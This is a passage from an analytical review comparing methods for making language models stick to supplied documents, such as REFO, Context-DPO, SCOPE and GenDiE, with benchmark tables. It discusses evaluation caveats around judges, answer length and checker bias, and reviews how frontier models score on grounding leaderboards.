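REFO leads in every column, and it also beat Context-DPO on all of these tests with Mistral 7B. But with Qwen2.5 7B, it did poorly on the ConFiQA questions with every fact altered, scoring 43.2%, compared with 40.2% for the unmodified model, 47.0% for Context-DPO, 50.4% for the attention-weighted version of REFO and 58.7% for DeCoRe. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently do best.

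Context-DPO has an advantage on ConFiQA because it trains on data from that benchmark, while DeCoRe involves no training. However, DeCoRe lowered Qwen2.5's score on single-fact questions from 82.7% to 68.8%, and Llama 3's by 18 points.

Training with SCOPE or Trust-Align can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, a side effect that appears in FollowBench scores but not in tests of faithfulness alone. After training with either method, Llama 3 usually failed even the easiest level of instructions. SCOPE also reduced Qwen2.5's score from 2.90 to 0.42 and Mistral's from 2.32 to 0.02. A model with scores this low would be nearly useless as a general assistant, because it couldn't reliably follow a request for a certain length or format. Context-DPO hardly changed the scores of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and it raised Mistral's to 2.52.

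### Whether SCOPE and Trust-Align had a fair test

These results are weak evidence against SCOPE itself. Duong and colleagues designed it for summarizing documents and turning tables into text, with a separate model and set of reference texts for each task. Wang and colleagues trained it on their own MS MARCO data, then tested it on short questions and general instructions.

The REFO paper uses the same data for both methods to make the comparison fair, but REFO needs only questions and passages, while SCOPE also needs a good reference text for each input. The paper's main text gives neither the source of these references nor the mixing rate used for SCOPE. Duong and colleagues had found that a bad rate makes a model repeat itself or learn almost nothing.

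Benchmark scores also depend on the starting model. SCOPE normally begins with a pretrained model that hasn't learned to follow instructions. If Wang and colleagues did the same, a FollowBench score near zero is unsurprising, and comparing it with the score of an instruction-following Llama 3 is misleading. When Duong and colleagues applied SCOPE to a model that already followed instructions, its average on general benchmarks barely changed.

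SCOPE's other results in this experiment varied widely. It nearly doubled Llama 3's score on the ConFiQA questions with every fact altered, but lowered its Memo-Trap score from 73.6% to 10.0%. Memo-Trap requires a model to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, so a model that can't follow instructions would fail even if it kept to a supplied document.

Trust-Align's 0.2% may instead come from refusals. The method teaches a model to refuse when the documents don't support an answer, and this test counts a refusal as wrong. ConFiQA's altered passages often contain details that still fit the original facts, which could lead the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused.

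At least one of their figures for Trust-Align must also be wrong. On ELI5, a test of long answers, they report that its Llama 3 version scored 11.4% on ROUGE-1 and 20.2% on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L can't be higher than ROUGE-1, because ROUGE-1 counts all the words an answer shares with the reference, while ROUGE-L counts only those in the same order.

Comparing REFO with Context-DPO is more informative, since both keep the model's ability to follow instructions and are meant for answering questions from passages.

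### From scores to unsupported answers

None of these percentages is a hallucination rate, because a response can contain the right name and several invented details. Entailment scores are also hard to convert into hallucination rates. GenDiE's best system raised the T5 score on ASQA from 57.5 to 82.0, but the main text by Li and colleagues doesn't state whether the checker judged sentences or whole answers, so this may not mean that unsupported content fell from 42.5% to 18.0%.

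Jia and colleagues trained models with a reward based on attention heads and measured the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence doesn't support. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 50.4% with ordinary retrieval to 24.7% with this training, a drop of 25.7 percentage points, or 51% in relative terms.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. This table also compares the method with MMOA-RAG, the similar system that rewards only overlap with a reference answer:

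| Model | Fall from ordinary retrieval | Fall from MMOA-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.1 points (59%) | 10.7 points (34%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.7 points (51%) | 5.6 points (19%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.6 points (37%) | 3.3 points (11%) |

MMOA-RAG achieved between 64% and 80% of the total reduction in hallucination without any reward for faithfulness, possibly because rewarding overlap penalizes extra words and so teaches the model to leave out unnecessary details. That can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning raised the overlap score by 9 to 10 points for all three models, yet hallucination rates rose slightly for Qwen3 and Llama 3, and from 44.3% to 52.4% for Llama 2.

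Length also makes it hard to translate a rate for answers into one for sentences. If each of an answer's $n$ sentences independently has a probability $p$ of being unsupported, the share of answers with an error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The share of Llama 3's answers containing a hallucination fell from 50.4% to 24.7%. If answers had four sentences both before and after training, the share of unsupported sentences would have fallen from about 16% to 7%. But if the trained model wrote only one or two sentences per answer, the same drop could occur with no change in the share of unsupported sentences. Jia and colleagues don't report answer lengths, and they prompt the model to be as brief as possible.

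The ratings came from GPT-4o-mini. A second judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gave a nearly identical hallucination rate for the trained Qwen3 (21.1%, against 21.2% from GPT-4o-mini) and a lower one for the trained Llama 2 (24.1% against 27.7%). The published check covers only trained models, so it doesn't confirm how much training reduced hallucination. Similar rates also don't show that the two judges flagged the same answers.

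The human ratings collected by Pham and colleagues suggest a smaller effect. Unsupported sentences fell by 8.4 points, or 25%, for Llama 3.1 8B. Their method and questions were different, but a developer who expects training to halve unsupported sentences is probably too optimistic.

### What prompting alone achieves

The best controlled comparison of prompting and training comes from Bi and colleagues. Their strongest prompt presents the passage as something that "Bob said" and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This table shows how often the models gave the passage's answer with a plain prompt, with the Bob prompt, and with a plain prompt after Context-DPO:

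| Model | Natural Questions: plain | Natural Questions: Bob | Natural Questions: trained | ConFiQA, one fact: plain | ConFiQA, one fact: Bob | ConFiQA, one fact: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.7 | 87.4 | 98.4 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 | 85.0 | 94.7 | 39.3 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

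On Natural Questions, the prompt alone achieves 71% to 85% of the gain from training. On ConFiQA, it achieves half to two-thirds of the gain for three of the models but makes Llama 3 slightly worse.

The stricter scoring on ConFiQA may explain Llama 3's result. With the "based on the given text" prompt, its responses to Natural Questions contained the passage's answer 86.3% of the time and the original answer 55.9% of the time, so at least 42% contained both and would fail under ConFiQA's rule.

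Training seems better than prompting at stopping the model from mentioning its own answer. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 mentioned the original answer in 26.0% of responses with the Bob prompt and 8.5% after training. This reduction is an advantage under a text-only policy but may be a loss under a weighing policy, because some of the missing mentions could have been useful warnings.

Worked examples help as well. Bi and colleagues gave models an altered fact, such as a new employer for someone, and asked a question that depended on it. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from one to five improved all four untrained models:

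| Model | Untrained, one example | Untrained, five examples | Trained, one example | Trained, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67.3% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8% | 67.9% | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 58.4% | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.0% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 81.8% |

For Llama 2, five examples did more than training. Training did more for the other three, and the best results came from using both.

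These experiments all concern conflicts, and newer models may need little more than a clear instruction to handle them. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, when five recent models were told to use only the document, they followed a false sentence in it essentially every time.

The evidence on long answers is less direct. In the ASQA test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o with two worked examples in its prompt scored 71.5 on T5 and 75.1 on AlignScore, slightly higher than the trained GenDiE model with greedy decoding (69.2 and 73.9). GenDiE was clearly more faithful than GPT-4o only when it also used beam search or sentence search. GPT-4o also found 47.2% of the known short answers, more than any version of GenDiE, though its wider knowledge probably helped. The researchers didn't test GPT-4o with a weaker prompt, so its scores don't show how much the prompt contributed.

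Bal and Puhan used a much stricter prompt for their biomedical questions. It told GPT-4o-mini to use only the documents, cite every claim, avoid speculation and reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when necessary. They too had no looser prompt for comparison. Answers written without documents scored low on relevance, possibly because the model often declined to answer, as instructed, but the published scores don't separate refusals from poor answers.

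A prompt can also require a check before the model answers. *Humains-Junior* (2025) describes one that has the model pick out key facts, test its claims against the document and include only those that pass. This adds about 3% to 5% to the token count, far less than most search methods do. The paper reports that a model with 3.8 billion weights matched GPT-4o's factual accuracy this way on FACTS Grounding, which uses much longer documents than ConFiQA.

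### How frontier models perform

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 tasks based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, explains that judges first reject responses that don't address the request, then check the rest for support. A failed response may therefore be evasive rather than unfaithful.

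When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, the best score in tests by Cheng and colleagues was 74.2%, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score was lower because the benchmark had changed its judges, not because models had become less faithful. Some later papers still describe the original three judges, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the benchmark produced it.

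Newer models don't always do better, even with the same judges. These are some of the scores reported by Cheng and colleagues, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points:

| Model | Grounding | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

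Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on the test of knowledge but lower on the test of faithfulness to a supplied document. This resembles the trend that Bi and colleagues saw in older models, but the GPT models don't fit it, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both tests. Knowledge and faithfulness seem to be largely separate abilities, and a new release can be worse than the previous one at either.

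By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the benchmark with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Several newer models have come out since, so current models can probably do better. However, Cheng and colleagues used judges so strict that a perfectly faithful model might score only about 78%. If GPT-5.2 faced the same judges, the test has little room left to measure progress.

Vectara runs another leaderboard, which tests how accurately models summarize articles. It introduced a harder version aimed at models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The original leaderboard used Vectara's checker, HHEM, which REFO also uses to select training pairs. A model trained with REFO could therefore score well on that leaderboard partly because its training favored answers that HHEM rates highly.

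Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge as a replacement because existing detectors had limitations. It gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, then uses the model to judge new answers. It covers question answering and text written from data as well as summaries, so it would test the methods discussed here better than summaries alone.

Cheng and colleagues report leaderboard scores for 15 commercial models but don't trace the differences to any training method. The scores don't show whether a leading model has had training like GenDiE's or REFO's, or whether such training would improve it further.

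### Models, documents and checkers

Nearly all the training experiments use models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and results may not carry over to stronger ones. The benefit also varies widely among models of similar size. On the ConFiQA questions with every fact altered, REFO gained 40 points or more with Llama 3 and Mistral but only 3 with Qwen2.5, though Qwen2.5 still had plenty of room to improve.

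The test documents are also unlike most real ones. ConFiQA pairs short, altered passages with answers that are often a single name. A company's documents are longer and mostly accurate, and a typical error in a model's answer is an added detail or a missing qualification. The main results for REFO, Context-DPO and GenDiE don't include FACTS Grounding, so they can't be compared directly with frontier models' results on long documents.

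When the same checker selects the training data and scores the results, it can exaggerate the improvement. Results from Li and colleagues give a rough estimate of this effect. When they used T5 to choose GenDiE's training pairs, the model's T5 score on ASQA was 2.1 points higher than with self-scoring, but its AlignScore was only 0.7 points higher. Not all of this difference is bias, because T5 scores generally moved more than AlignScore in their experiments. The effect could be much larger over several rounds of training or with reinforcement learning.

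Human ratings would help settle such questions, but the main results for REFO, Context-DPO and GenDiE rely entirely on automatic scoring. Duong and colleagues used human raters for SCOPE, on 125 tables, but the raters judged short descriptions rather than long answers from retrieved documents.

Outside replications are rare too. Wang and colleagues confirmed that Context-DPO makes models follow altered passages more often, but they were comparing it with their own method, which they had more reason to tune. It would be useful for an independent team to train the same recent model with each method, then have people check every sentence of its answers about ordinary documents.
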